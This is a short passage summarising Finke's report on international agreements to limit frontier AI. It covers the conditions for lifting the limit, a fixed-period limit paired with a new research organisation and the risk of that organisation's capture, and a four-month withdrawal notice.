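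Most proposals for an agreement to limit AI would lift the limit once AI is safe, so someone would also have to judge whether relaxing it is justified or the agreement is eroding. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, climate, ozone and other subjects, and found that none specifies the conditions for declaring its purpose fulfilled and ending the whole treaty. They mainly describe how a dissatisfied member can leave.

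Finke argues that companies would work hard to meet any condition for raising the limit, whatever its purpose, while others might try to keep the limit after the danger had passed. A good condition has to be accurate under pressure from both sides, but more accurate conditions tend to be harder to verify. Whether AI is safe enough is the right question, but nobody can measure the answer precisely. It is easy to verify that ten years have passed, but this doesn't show that AI is safe. Developers who expected the limit to expire on a fixed date could also spend the years before then preparing to race on the day it ended.

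His recommendation combines the two. The limit would hold for a fixed period, and a new organisation founded at the start would use that time to research the conditions for safe development before anyone writes them down. But everyone with an interest in the outcome would also have several years to influence the organisation, so this remedy for erosion creates a new risk of capture.

Finke would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, because governments may refuse to join an agreement they can't leave. He suggests four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up, members could then leave in time to stay ahead of it. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites, and shorter than the year in the draft halt treaty. The remaining members would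 want more time to change the departing country's mind or prepare for it to resume development.
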